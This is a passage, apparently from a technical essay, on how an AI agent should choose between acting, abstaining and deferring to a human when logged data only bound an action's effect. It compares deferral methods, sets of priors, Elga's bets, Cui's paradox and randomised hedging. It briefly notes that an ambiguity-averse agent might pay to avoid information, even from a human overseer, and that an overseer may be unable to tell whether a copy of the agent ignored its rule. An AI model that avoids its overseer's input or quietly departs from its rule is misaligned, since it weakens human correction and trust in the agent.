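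The interval rule in this experiment used the same bounds as CARED. CARED still did better at equal deferral rates, so its advantage came from learning about the expert, not from tighter bounds. But the recorded features included whether the mother had worked, which indicated the expert's skill, so CARED could learn when to rely on the expert. If the expert's skill varied with something unrecorded, the agent could learn only its average.

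CARED also cannot switch to a different expert, because the log does not show what that expert would have decided. It assumes that the experts will behave as they did before the agent was introduced, and the safety of deferral depends partly on that assumption.

### Worst-case weights

Gao and Yin's older method has the same goal but works differently. It trains a router, which gives the probability of sending a case to a human, together with a policy for the cases the agent keeps. Training adjusts both to improve the worst case. The method scores cases sent to a human by the logged outcome plus an explicit penalty for asking. For the others, it uses the same kind of worst-case weighting as Kallus and Zhou.

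Suppose the method is used to find an improvement over the engineers' own practice in the repair log. If half of the untried failures resolved unaided, the engineers' success rate is 0.62, or 0.59 after subtracting 0.03 for their time. With Λ at 1.5, the worst-case success rate from repairing everything is 0.63, so the agent repairs everything. With Λ at 2, it is 0.57, so the agent defers. The interval rule would act at both values of Λ, since both are below 3.5. That rule does not use the engineers' results, so it can defer too little as well as too much.

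Gao and Yin prove a guarantee like Kallus and Zhou's, again provided that Λ is large enough. Theirs covers improvement over the humans working alone as well as over a baseline policy. Their limits on the weights are just as loose, so the method can defer to humans on cases where exact bounds would favour one action.

The method can also choose among several humans with different access to hidden information. Gao and Yin tested it on data about home-equity loans and stroke treatment, with three simulated decision makers, one of whom used much more unrecorded information than the others. The version that chose among them did best when the assumed values of Λ were correct. When those values were too high, it did worse but still beat the baseline of never treating.

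In a further test, the researchers used real decisions by five people who had labelled sentences as scientific or not, although they simulated the rewards and created the confounding by removing some cases. The method did best over a wide range of assumed values. This is some evidence that it can work when people do not behave as the worst case predicts, but labelling sentences is very different from prescribing drugs or repairing a running service.

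### Deferring when the bounds overlap

In *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticise CARED for using a single noisy outcome in the cost of deferring. In their example, the bounds are 5 to 15 for the first action and 8 to 18 for the second, which the expert chose. For the same recorded patient features, the conservative cost of deferring is −12 if the outcome was 17 but −4 if it was 9.

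Their method uses only the positions of the two intervals. The probability of deferring is the length of their overlap divided by the length of the range they cover together:

7 ÷ 13 ≈ 0.54

The method calculates the probabilities of the two actions from the difference between the midpoints, 13 − 10 = 3. It divides this difference by the combined length of 13, so that wide bounds make the choice less confident, and converts the result into probabilities of 0.39 and 0.61. A model learns to predict all three numbers from the recorded features, and the agent picks the option with the highest number.

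In this example the agent acts because 0.61 is more than 0.54, whereas the interval rule would defer. The two action probabilities add up to 1, so one of them is at least 0.5, and the agent defers only if the overlap covers more than half of the combined range. This helps explain why, in tests on 200 versions of the infant-health data, the method consistently deferred less than a third as often as CARED. Its average results were better than those of nearly all the other learned policies.

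The overlap measure fails in the repair example. The success rate without the repair is known to be exactly 0.50, so its interval is a single point and the overlap has length zero. This makes the probability of deferring zero, and the agent repairs everything. The probability would still be zero if the repair's success rate could be anything from 0 to 1. Without the earlier record, the bounds would be 0.42 to 0.82 with the repair and 0.20 to 0.80 without it. The probability of deferring would then be 0.61, just above the 0.60 for repairing, so the agent would defer. Knowing more about the status quo is a good reason to defer less often, but it doesn't justify ruling out deferral regardless of the possible harm.

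Because Li and colleagues' method leaves out the expert's outcomes, it would defer equally often in two logs that had the same bounds but experts of very different skill. Over a large log, the noise in single outcomes mostly averages out, so the outcomes are evidence of how well the expert does. Li and colleagues' main theorem shows that good training brings the agent's results close to those of the policy that the three probabilities define, but not that this policy defers the right cases.

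Li and colleagues also ran 10 trials of the synthetic experiment. They report that CARED's results became significantly worse when the assumed Λ was far from the true one, while their own method remained stable. This conflicts with Ghoummaid and Shalit, who found CARED robust at every value. Differences in how each team set up and tuned CARED could explain the disagreement. Both teams have released their code, so others could check. Until someone does, a designer should not count on CARED to tolerate a badly chosen Λ.

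All three research teams used versions of the same simulation, in which an expert tends to know the right answer, so their results support one another less than three independent experiments would.

### When more data would help

An agent may also defer because its log is short. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation, using "abstaining" to mean deferring to an expert or a safe default. In its model, deferring yields the average of the two actions' outcomes plus a fixed bonus p, so it is better than either action whenever the size of the effect is less than 2p.

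Their algorithm starts with a set of permitted policies, such as short decision trees, and splits the log in two. On the first half, it finds the policy with the best estimated result and all others that are nearly as good. It then changes each of the others to defer wherever they disagree with the best one. On the second half, it picks the changed policy with the highest estimated value, including the bonus. The agent therefore defers only where policies that are hard to rank from the data would make different choices.

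Sawarni and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most a constant times

(d log(n/d) + log(1/δ)) / (p n κ²)

Here n is the number of logged cases, d measures how varied the permitted policies are, and κ is the lowest probability with which either action was chosen for any kind of case. Ignoring the logarithm, ten times as much data reduces this limit tenfold. Without the bonus, the same reduction takes about a hundred times as much data, because the limit shrinks only with the square root of n. The bonus speeds up learning because the agent can defer in the cases that are hardest to learn, where the two actions are almost equally good.

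This regret compares the agent's value, including the bonus, with that of the best permitted policy that never defers. The faster rate is therefore a real gain only if deferring earns the bonus. In the repair example, deferring to a human who knows the sign of the effect t gains |t|/2 − 0.03 over a coin toss. This is negative when |t| < 0.06, so a fixed bonus overstates the value of asking in the close cases where the algorithm tends to defer.

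The algorithm can also improve an existing policy safely. The agent follows the existing policy wherever it would have deferred, and adopts the combined policy only if a statistical test on separate data shows an improvement. In more than 2,000 simulated runs, the agent adopted a worse policy at most 5% of the time, as intended. With 1,000 or more cases, it found improvements more often than the alternatives. With 500 or fewer cases, a simpler method that tests only the best-looking policy did better.

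All of these guarantees assume no hidden confounding. Under that assumption, the effect in the repair log is exactly +0.20. With a short log, the agent might defer because it could not yet estimate that figure well. As the log grew, the agent would become more certain of +0.20, and with any bonus below 0.10 it would eventually repair every failure without asking, even if the true effect were −0.08.

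## Should the agent have a probability for what no data can show?

The four rules differ first in how they treat q, the success rate the repair would have had in the failures that engineers left alone. A Bayesian agent has a probability distribution for q, and the log never changes it. The other three rules use only the limits on q. Many philosophers and statisticians prefer an intermediate position because they think evidence can support a range of probabilities without supporting an exact one.

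Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that an agent should have exact probabilities, but first gives an example of evidence that seems too unspecific to support one. A stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact probability that the next object is toothpaste looks arbitrary, and a faster computer would not help, because the problem is in the evidence. An agent is in much the same position when it has to judge how often a repair would have worked in cases where nobody tried it and nobody recorded why.

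### A set of priors

Robust Bayes gives the agent a set of priors instead of one. Suppose again that only the two ends of the range, −0.08 and +0.32, are possible. The designer will not name an exact probability of harm but can defend the claim that it lies between 20% and 50%. The average payoffs then also become ranges:

- acting: 0.12 to 0.24
- deferring: 0.13 to 0.226
- abstaining: 0

Acting and deferring are both better than abstaining under every prior in the set, so the agent can rule out abstaining without an exact probability. Which of the other two is better depends on the prior, because the range includes 37.5%, the probability at which the better option switches between acting and deferring. A maxmin agent defers, as it did with a cap of 50%. Maximality, a more permissive rule, excludes an option only if some other option is better under every prior, so here it allows both acting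 and deferring.

A set of priors makes use of something the designer knows, since with no prior at all the agent could not have ruled out abstaining. But the limits of the set come from the same source as a single prior, and the logged data cannot correct them, so they are still arbitrary. The set can still be an improvement, because experts who refuse to name a single probability may well agree that it is "no more than half".

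### Averaging over what the log can reveal

The hybrid method of Christensen and colleagues, which uses probabilities only for what the data can reveal, has four steps when applied to the repair log:

1. Describe the uncertainty about what an endless log would show, meaning the share of failures repaired and the success rate among them. The agent can use a posterior for this, or a bootstrap, which recomputes the estimates on many resampled copies of the log.
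2. For each possible pair of values, compute the bounds on the effect and the largest regret of each option within those bounds.
3. Average each option's largest regret over the possible pairs.
4. Choose the option with the smallest average.

The prior in step 1 stops mattering as the log grows, and the bootstrap doesn't use one. With an infinite log there is nothing left to average, so the agent defers, as it does under minimax regret. If the method used losses instead of regrets, which it also allows, the agent would abstain, like a maximin agent. A designer who adopts the hybrid still has to choose between regrets and losses.

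Averaging over sampling uncertainty can change the decision when the log is short. Suppose the designer sets the sensitivity parameter Λ at 3.5, where the estimated lower bound on the effect is zero. An agent that plugs the estimates into the bounds calculates that acting has no possible regret, so it repairs everything however short the log is. But the true lower bound may be below zero, in which case acting can do harm. The chance that it is above zero doesn't offset this in the average, because regret can't be negative. The largest regret from acting, averaged over the sampling uncertainty, is about 0.04 with 25 logged failures and about 0.02 with 100. Deferring loses 0.03, so the hybrid agent defers with the shorter log and acts with the longer one.

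Averaging can also make an agent more willing to act. Christensen and colleagues used 14 randomised trials of job training to decide whether to offer it to young people in Germany. They assumed that the effects in two populations differ by at most a fixed multiple of how different the populations are. Each trial then gives a lower bound on the effect in Germany, and the decision uses the highest. For young men, the two highest estimates were −0.319, from an American trial, and −0.330, from a Brazilian one, with a typical standard error of 0.034. Either true bound could be the higher, so the higher of the two, averaged over this uncertainty, is above −0.319, and the possible harm is smaller than the estimates alone suggest. The hybrid method recommends the training, while plugging in the estimates does not. For young women, both methods recommend it.

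Christensen and colleagues prove that, by their own standard, any rule that behaves differently from theirs in large samples is worse. That standard assumes the worst case for whatever the data leave open, so a Bayesian would not accept it. The recommendation for young men also depends on the assumed multiple. They set it at ten times the value in an earlier study because, with the earlier value, no effect was compatible with all the trials.

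### Planning before the data and choosing after

The hybrid is a form of robust Bayes. Its set of priors combines one prior for what the agent can learn from the log with every possible conditional prior for the rest. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues compare fixing a rule before the data arrive with choosing afterwards, for an agent with multiple priors. The two approaches generally lead to different rules, whether or not the agent may hedge.

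Suppose an endless log would show that the effect lies either between −0.10 and +0.30 (the good range) or between −0.30 and +0.10 (the bad range), and the agent considers these equally likely. A short report indicates the correct range 80% of the time. The agent is not allowed to hedge. It can defer to a human who knows the sign of the effect, but the human is busy, so deferring carries a penalty of 0.10.

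Suppose the agent plans to act after a good report and abstain after a bad one, and the good range is correct. If the effect is −0.10, the plan is wrong whenever the report is good, for an average regret of 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08. If the effect is +0.30, the plan is wrong whenever the report is bad, for an average regret of 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06. The worse of these is 0.08, and by symmetry the worst average regret is also 0.08 if the bad range is correct. Deferring has a regret of 0.10, so the agent plans to follow the report.

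Now a good report arrives. The good range has a probability of 80%, and the worst effect in it is −0.10. The bad range has a probability of 20%, and the worst effect in it is −0.30. The average worst regret from acting is

0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.14

This is more than 0.10, so the agent drops its plan and defers, although nothing surprising has happened. After each report, it guards against the worst case, which is the bottom of the range when it is about to act and the top when it is about to abstain. But the effect is the same whichever report arrives, so it cannot be at both ends. An agent accounts for this if it plans ahead, but not if it chooses after seeing the report.

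If the agent could hedge and had no human to ask, it would plan to act in 92% of cases after a good report, but once it received such a report, it would prefer to act in 75%.

Christensen and colleagues avoid the conflict by judging plans in the second way from the start, with a separate worst case for each possible report. Their agent would plan to defer and then do so. They accept that this problem is more adversarial than the usual one, but the adversary must stay within the identified set, and the answer is much easier to compute. They know of no exact minimax rule, even for the simplest yes-or-no case, when the agent has to estimate the bounds and may not randomise. Still, a designer who can fix a rule in advance and hold the agent to it has a reason to prefer the planned rule, because its average regret in this example is at most 0.08.

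### When learning widens the range

An agent with a set of priors can become less certain as it learns. Suppose half of a service's components come from factory A and half from factory B. A patch is worth 0.30 on a component from A and −0.10 on one from B, so it is worth 0.10 on average and the agent applies it. A sensor shows which factory a component came from, but if its wires are crossed, it shows the wrong one. The agent's probability that the wiring is correct ranges from 10% to 90%.

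If the sensor shows A, the probability that the component came from A equals the probability that the wiring is correct, which is anywhere from 10% to 90%. If it shows B, the probability of A equals the probability that the wires are crossed, which has the same range. Either reading therefore widens the probability of A from exactly 50% to a range of 10% to 90%. This effect is called dilation, and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld and the statistician Larry Wasserman analysed it in 1993.

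After either reading, the worst average payoff of the patch is 0.1 × 0.30 − 0.9 × 0.10 = −0.06, so a maxmin agent leaves the component alone and gets 0. Without the reading it would have had 0.10. If it foresees its own reaction, it will therefore give up as much as 0.10 to avoid looking at the sensor. By Good's theorem, no agent with a single prior would do this. If the information came from a human overseer instead of a sensor, the same agent might avoid hearing it.

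Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that ambiguity aversion is not a rational response to missing probabilities, because it can make agents averse to information and sensitive to irrelevant sunk costs. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that information still has positive value for such agents, but that they also benefit from being able to commit to a plan. The sensor example fits this reply. Before the reading, the agent's best plan is to apply the patch whatever the sensor shows, and that plan is still worth 0.10. Looking at the sensor does harm only because the agent expects to abandon the plan afterwards.

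The conflict goes back to an urn devised by Ellsberg. One third of the balls are red, and the rest are green or blue in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on green, and on "green or blue" than on "red or blue". Suppose they then learn, before choosing, that the ball is not blue. Both choices are now between red and green, so whichever they prefer, they reverse one of their earlier preferences. They could avoid the reversal only by taking account of what they would have won on a blue ball. Hill (2020) discusses the same urn and argues that standard treatments misstate the principle of dynamic consistency, and that a better statement removes the tension. Even if Hill is right, a designer has to decide whether the agent keeps to its plan or reconsiders after each piece of news.

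Partial identification alone does not make an agent refuse information. In *Prior-Free Blackwell* (Rosenthal, 2025), a maximin agent sees the whole distribution of records that a data source generates, as it would with an endless log. It keeps every state distribution that fits and maximises its worst-case average payoff over them. Write E for the matrix that gives the probability of each record in each state, and E′ for the matrix of a rival source. Rosenthal proves that E guarantees at least as much as E′ in every decision problem exactly when E′ = ΓE for some matrix Γ. Equivalently, E never leaves the agent with a state distribution that E′ would rule out. If so, E guarantees at least as much because the worst case over a smaller set cannot be worse. Leaving a new column out of an endless log would therefore never raise this agent's guaranteed payoff. The trouble with the sensor comes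 from updating a set of priors on a single reading.

### Elga's two bets

Elga's argument against sets of priors concerns two bets on some claim H. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. The agent knows in advance that it will be offered A and then B, and that its opinion of H will not change in between. Taking both bets wins $5 for certain, so rejecting both makes no sense.

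An agent with a single probability never rejects both bets, because it rejects A only if H is more than 60% likely and B only if H is less than 40% likely. Suppose instead that the agent's probability for H ranges from 10% to 80%. The average payoff of A runs from −$5 to +$12.50, and that of B from −$7.50 to +$10. A permissive rule makes each bet optional, so the agent may reject both. A defender of probability ranges could adopt a stricter rule, such as valuing every bet at the midpoint of the range, 45%. The agent would then pay up to $45 for a ticket worth $100 if H is true. Elga objects that if the evidence is too vague to determine a probability, it is strange for it to determine an exact price.

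The philosopher Isaac Levi had already accepted the consequence that Elga finds absurd. He saw no obligation to use the same probability in two separate choices. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that Elga's argument fails if an imprecise probability is a case of vagueness. At every exact probability from 10% to 80%, at least one of the bets is worth taking, though which one varies, so someone who is vague between those values might still be bound to take one. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also argues that Elga did not fully establish the case against imprecise probabilities.

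In the most important reply, Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that the argument does not cover an agent that looks ahead and maximises its worst average payoff. If that agent takes A, it will also take B, because a sure $5 is better than holding A alone, which might average −$5. If it refuses A, it will refuse B. It therefore takes A, then B, and wins the $5. Elga adds that such an agent will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information, as in the sensor example.

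The argument still applies to agents that judge each choice in isolation, like the cautious agent that refused two tickets at 0.45 each and missed a guaranteed profit. Many software agents work this way, handling one request at a time without knowing what the next will be.

Elga's conclusion requires the agent to have an exact probability but does not determine which one. The agents that chose differently on the same repair log because their priors differed would all pass Elga's test. A single prior keeps an agent from contradicting itself, but the agent can still be confidently wrong about q. A developer who installs the same prior in a thousand agents copies any error in it to all of them.

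### Cui's paradox

Cui (2021), in *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification*, compares several criteria and concludes that no rule is optimal in an absolute sense when data only bound the effect. The criteria agree whenever the bounds exclude zero, but otherwise the optimal rule depends on which criterion is chosen.

Cui's paradox shows how much can depend on this. In the example, half of the people belong to group 0 and half to group 1. The treatment raises the chance of success by 0.20 in both groups, and there is no hidden confounding, but the analyst knows neither fact. The analyst bounds the effect using an instrumental variable, which influences who gets the treatment but affects the outcome in no other way. The bounds are −0.293 to +0.307 for group 0 and −0.302 to +0.298 for group 1.

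| Criterion | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-case success rate (maximin) | Treat | Treat |
| Highest best-case success rate (maximax) | Do not treat | Do not treat |
| Smallest largest regret, without hedging | Treat | Do not treat |
| Highest average, with an even-spread prior on the effect | Treat | Do not treat |
| Treat only if the effect is certain to be positive | Do not treat | Do not treat |

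Maximin and maximax use the bounds on each success rate separately. In group 0, the rate is between 0.24 and 0.34 with treatment and between 0.03 and 0.53 without it. Maximin therefore chooses treatment because its lower bound is higher, while maximax chooses no treatment because its upper bound is higher.

Cui focuses on minimax regret. An analyst who assumes there is no hidden confounding correctly treats everyone. An analyst who allows for confounding but looks only at the whole population finds that the treatment's effect lies between about −0.298 and +0.302, and also treats everyone. An analyst who allows for confounding and looks at each group separately withholds a helpful treatment from group 1. Using the better information about groups lowers the largest possible regret slightly, from 0.298 to 0.296, but also lowers the actual success rate by 0.10.

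The ordinary analysis succeeded because Cui built the example without confounding. The same data would also fit an effect of −0.30 in group 1, so this success does not show that the worry about confounding was a mistake. The example is better evidence against basing a firm decision on an interval centred almost exactly on zero, where a shift of less than 0.01 reverses the recommendation. It does not favour a single prior either, since the agent with the even spread makes the same mistake.

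Cui suggests running an ordinary analysis first and then checking it against the bounds. In data on 3,010 young American men, used to identify who would earn more by continuing their education beyond high school, the check left most of the ordinary recommendations unchanged. But the procedure assumes no hidden confounding wherever the bounds contain zero. An agent applying it to the repair log would start from an effect of +0.20, find that the bounds do not rule this out, and repair every failure.

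### What evidence could settle

Evidence from past repairs could partly settle whether designers can supply good priors. Someone could collect repairs where experts stated a prior for the untried cases and engineers later tried the repair in those cases. If about 90% of the results fell inside the experts' 90% ranges, this forecasting record would give a designer a reason to give the agent a single prior, even though the present log contains no evidence about q. If the experts were often wrong, their errors would show how wide a set of priors needs to be. Where a trial is safe, measuring q is better still. A hundred random trials among the untried failures would give the effect to within about 0.04.

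In practice, the answer also depends on whether developers can hold an agent to a plan. Reversing a plan and accepting a loss to avoid information are serious faults in an agent that reconsiders at every step, but they matter much less in one that follows a rule its designer fixed in advance.

No experiment can show how much average benefit to give up for a better guarantee, or whether a missed benefit is as bad as an equal harm. Dominance cannot settle these questions either, because Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that every rule is admissible. The questions are about values, and the people who bear the consequences may answer them differently. Cui proposes asking each person how they feel about risk and building the answer into the rule for their case. The answers would affect only cases where the bounds contain zero.

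## Should the agent hedge by randomising?

Evidence alone also cannot settle whether an agent may treat identical cases differently. In the repair example, a minimax-regret agent with no human to ask repairs a random 80% of failures and leaves the rest alone.

### Diversification

*Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009) supports such splits with a hypothetical fatal disease called x-pox. One of its two treatments always works and the other never does, but nobody knows which is which. Everyone needs treatment at once, and taking both is fatal. A health agency that gives everyone the same treatment saves either the whole population or nobody. If it gives each treatment to half the population, half survive for certain.

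Manski compares splitting patients between two treatments to holding both stocks and bonds. The agency can make two types of error, giving treatment A when B is better and giving B when A is better. Giving everyone the same treatment rules out one type but risks making the other for every patient. Splitting patients guarantees some errors but limits how many. An individual patient can't diversify, because each patient receives only one treatment and either lives or dies.

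An expected-value agent has no reason to hedge if its payoff is simply the number of successes. It may hedge if each further loss matters more than the last. Manski (2005), in *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks*, works this out for a payoff equal to the logarithm of the success rate. Suppose the agent puts 70% on an effect of −0.08 and 30% on +0.32, so the average effect is +0.04. Counting successes, it repairs everything. With the logarithm, it repairs a fraction

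0.5 × 0.04 / (0.08 × 0.32) = 0.78

where 0.5 is the success rate without the repair. So an agent can have a reason to diversify under either rule, but under minimax regret it does so even when every success counts equally.

### Learning from the split

A random split is also an experiment, and its results can inform later splits. Manski's example is a school district that may add a summer programme before high school. Pupils complete 2.7 grades of high school on average without it, and with it the average could be anything from 0 to 4. Under the minimax-regret rule, the district puts (4 − 2.7)/4, or 32.5%, of the first year's pupils in the programme. A year later, 90% of them have passed their first grade of high school, which narrows the range to between 0.9 and 3.9 and raises the share to 40%. In the following years the share rises to 50%, 70% and finally 100%, when the programme's average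 turns out to be 3.1. Each year's split is the best one for that year's pupils under the rule, so nobody bears extra risk for the sake of later pupils.

If the repair agent repaired a random 80% of failures, it would repair some of the kind that the engineers used to leave alone, and the log lacks such repairs. After 1,000 failures, the agent would know the repair's overall success rate with a standard error of about 0.02. It could also use the 200 unrepaired failures to check whether the earlier record still holds. But learning does not justify a share as high as 80%. Repairing 100 randomly chosen failures would give a standard error of 0.05 and expose far fewer cases to possible harm.

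### Unequal treatment and spillovers

Manski reports that people accept diversified investments but object to diversified treatment of human beings, because it seems to violate the principle of treating equals equally. He answers that everyone has the same chance of each treatment, even though they end up with different ones. Democracies already accept this in jury service, random tax audits and draft lotteries, though they did not adopt those policies to cope with uncertainty about what works. Randomised medical trials are closer to the agent's situation, because medical ethics allows them only when nobody knows which treatment is better. Components have no claim to equal treatment, but the customers who depend on them may.

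A second objection is that hedging fails when one case affects another. In Manski's example, a government could regulate only some carbon emitters, but all of them share one climate. The formula for the 80% split assumes that repairing a fraction of failures produces the same fraction of the total effect. Suppose instead that a harmful repair corrupts a shared database, so that a single repair does all the damage. Repairing 80% of failures then risks the full loss of 0.08 and gives up a fifth of any benefit. The split's largest regret is 0.08, the same as for repairing everything.

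### Many rules with the same guarantee

A designer who accepts hedging must still choose among many ways to do it. In the normal model, the agent sees an estimate Y that varies around μ with standard deviation σ, and the true effect lies within k of μ. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that when k is more than about 1.25σ, infinitely many rules achieve the smallest possible maximum regret, k/2.

This happens because only μ = 0, where the data reveal nothing about the sign of the effect, limits what a rule can achieve. At other values of μ there is slack, and rules can differ without exceeding k/2. Consider rules that add symmetric random noise to Y and act if the sum is positive. For the regret to peak at μ = 0, the sampling noise and the added noise together must have a probability density of 1/(2k) at zero. With no added noise the density is 1/(σ√(2π)), which is too high when k is large.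 Normal noise of the right size brings it down, and so does noise spread evenly between −r and r, provided that

r = k(2Φ(r/σ) − 1)

where Φ is the normal distribution function. (The accepted version of the paper prints this with a sign reversed in one place, but its later statements and the equation in Qiu and Stoye agree with the form above.) With evenly spread noise, the agent never acts if Y is below −r and always acts if Y is above r. In between, it acts with probability (Y + r)/(2r). Every mixture of this linear rule and the normal-noise rule is also optimal, which is why there are infinitely many.

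Every optimal rule randomises for some data if it depends on the data only through the estimate and never becomes less likely to act as the estimate rises. An agent could avoid explicit randomisation by using the last digits of its estimate in place of a coin flip, but its choices would then switch back and forth as the estimate rose. Montiel Olea and colleagues consider such rules unnatural.

Among rules with symmetric, single-peaked noise, the linear rule randomises over the narrowest range of estimates, because noise confined to a narrower range would put too much density near zero. With σ = 1 and k = 2, r is about 1.88. At Y = 1 the agent acts with probability 0.77, close to the 0.79 under normal noise. At Y = 2.5, where the estimated bounds are 0.5 and 4.5, the agent always acts under the linear rule, but under normal noise it does not act 2% of the time.

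With a long repair log, r approaches k = 0.20, and the linear rule gives (0.12 + 0.20)/0.40 = 80%. This matches the split for known bounds, whereas the normal-noise rule gives 77%.

Less randomising can also mean less caution. At σ = 1 and Y = 1, the agent always acts when k is at most 1.46. At k = 1.46, the estimated bounds run from −0.46 to +2.46, so they include substantial harm.

Qiu and Stoye apply the linear rule to a Colombian programme that subsidises college for able students from poor families. They ask whether the government should raise the required ability score. For the largest increase they consider, the estimated change in net benefit is about −$6,400 per affected student. The data show the subsidy's effect only at the current threshold, so k depends on how fast that effect can change with ability. At the three rates they try, k is about $4,100, $8,200 and $12,200, and the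 rule raises the threshold with probability 0, 11% and 24%. They call these rates ad hoc, so the amount of hedging depends on a number that does not come from the data.

### Comparing rules by profiled regret

To choose among rules with the same maximum regret, Montiel Olea and colleagues calculate profiled regret. They hold a quantity that data can reveal, such as μ, at a fixed value and find the largest average regret over all the effects compatible with it. Repeating this for each μ gives a curve instead of a single number. For σ = 1 and k = 2, some points on the curves are:

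| μ | Possible effects | Follow the sign of Y | Normal noise | Linear rule | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 to 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | −1.7 to 2.3 | 1.05 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.15 |
| 1 | −1 to 3 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0 to 4 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1 to 5 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 2.50 |

The linear rule does better than normal noise at every μ except zero, where they tie. This holds for many other values of k and σ, though when k is only slightly above the switch point, normal noise may do better for small nonzero μ. Profiled regret also rules out the coin toss, which ordinary dominance cannot do under partial identification.

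In the table, an agent that follows the sign of Y has slightly higher maximum regret than one that hedges, but much lower regret once μ reaches 2. A designer who expects most repairs to have clear effects could reasonably accept a 5% weaker guarantee. Minimax regret does not allow this trade, because it ranks rules only by their maximum regret.

### Penalising large regrets

All these rules average regret over the data sets the agent might see, so a small chance of a large regret can count the same as a certain small one. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2024), in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, propose averaging the square of regret instead. Mean square regret equals the square of the average regret plus the variance of regret, so it penalises rules whose regret varies widely from one data set to another.

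They first study problems where enough data would reveal the effect. Suppose a trial of a new treatment produces 100 successes and 99 failures, counted as +1 and −1, and the status quo is worth 0. A rule that follows the average treats everyone, but if one success had been a failure, it would treat nobody. Their rule treats 54% of people, and the same change would lower that only to 46%. In another example, the true effect is 1 and the agent sees one reading with a standard deviation of 1. If the agent follows the sign of the reading, it has a 16% chance of the largest possible regret. Their rule raises the average regret from 0.16 to 0.21 but cuts the chance of a regret above 0.95 to 1.4%.

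*Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification*, by Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023), extends this to effects that data only bound. In the normal model, the best fraction to treat is

exp(2aY/σ) / (1 + exp(2aY/σ))

where a is about 1.23 if k is zero and falls towards zero as k grows relative to σ. The fraction is always strictly between 0 and 1, however narrow the bounds. With σ = 1 and Y = 1, the two criteria compare as follows:

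| k | Share treated, average regret (linear rule when hedging) | Share treated, mean square regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 92% |
| 1 | 100% | 82% |
| 2 | 77% | 72% |

Under ordinary regret, the agent hedges only when partial identification is severe, but under squared regret, sampling uncertainty alone is enough to make it hedge. It then hedges even when its estimated bounds exclude harm. For example, at k = 2 and Y = 3, the bounds are 1 and 5, yet the agent leaves about 6% of cases untreated. This happens because squared regret gives large regrets extra weight, which a designer may or may not want.

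### One action, many cases, many copies

Under the ordinary minimax-regret theorems, acting in 80% of cases and acting everywhere with probability 80% count as the same choice. Qiu and Stoye state that the randomisation can be fractional or all-or-nothing. Both have the same average regret, but their results can differ greatly.

With many separate cases, the split itself protects the agent. If the agent makes an independent draw for each of 1,000 failures, with an 80% chance of repair, the share it repairs will typically be within about 1.3 percentage points of 80%. The shortfall is then very likely to be near or below 0.064 per failure, whatever the true effect, provided that repairing one failure doesn't affect the others.

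Suppose the agent can install the repair only on the whole service at once and cannot undo it. If it tosses one coin and the true effect is +0.32, it has an 80% chance of no regret and a 20% chance of a regret of 0.32, for an average of 0.064. The theorem guarantees only a limit on this average in each state, not on the regret from a single toss. An agent that reconsidered after the coin came up "abstain" would face a largest possible regret of 0.32 and want to toss again, so even this guarantee depends on the agent sticking to the result.

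Squared regret distinguishes splitting the cases from tossing one coin for all of them. With known bounds, splitting the cases 80–20 has a maximum squared regret of 0.064², or 0.0041, while acting everywhere has 0.0064. The best single coin toss, which acts everywhere with probability 94%, lowers this only to 0.0060. Kitagawa and colleagues make a similar point about data that contain no information on the sign of the effect. Using such data like a coin toss, to decide whether to treat everyone or no one, can be optimal for average regret, but for mean square regret the only optimal choice is to treat exactly half the population. Randomising a single irreversible action therefore gives little protection to a designer who cares about the size of the actual loss.

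Many copies of one AI agent may look like the first situation but behave like the second. None of these works discusses such copies, so this is an inference from Manski's 2005 distinction between treating a fixed fraction of a population and letting chance determine the fraction. Suppose 1,000 copies each handle one failure and repair it with probability 80%. If they choose independently, the share repaired has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. If every pair of choices has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is about 13 points, and adding more copies hardly reduces it. If all the copies use the same random seed, they all repair or all abstain. Copies that randomise using the last digits of an estimate from a shared log would have the same problem.

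A designer can avoid this by having one scheduler assign the repair to a fixed share of failures. Giving each copy of the agent its own random seed would also work, but it is harder for an overseer to check. An overseer who sees a single copy abstain cannot tell whether the copy drew that action at random or ignored the rule. With a scheduler, the overseer can compare each copy's action with its assignment.

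## Is handing the decision to a human safe?

So far, the repair example has assumed that the human always knows whether the repair helps and answers at once, and that asking adds a fixed loss of 0.03. Real people make mistakes, take time and get tired, so a designer may have only bounds on the effect of deferring to them.

### A human who is sometimes wrong

Suppose the human picks the better of acting and abstaining with probability h, whatever the true effect t. A mistake loses |t|, so deferring has an average regret of

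0.03 + (1 − h)|t|

which is largest at t = +0.32. Without the human, the agent's best plan was to repair 80% of failures, with a maximum regret of 0.064. Deferring every case beats that plan only if 0.03 + 0.32(1 − h) is below 0.064, which requires h above about 0.89.

A less reliable human can still help with some of the cases. Under the prior with 80% on −0.08 and 20% on +0.32, every split between acting and abstaining has an average regret of 0.064. The average size of the effect is 0.128, so deferring has an average regret of 0.03 + 0.128(1 − h). Deferring can lower the maximum regret below 0.064 only if this average is below 0.064, which requires h above about 0.73. Above that value, the best plan never abstains. It defers a fraction 1/(1 + 3(1 − h)) of cases, which makes the regret equal at both ends of the range. The agent acts in the other cases, because the human's worst mistake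 is to refuse a repair that would help.

| Chance that the human is right (h) | Largest regret from deferring every case | Best plan | Largest regret of that plan |
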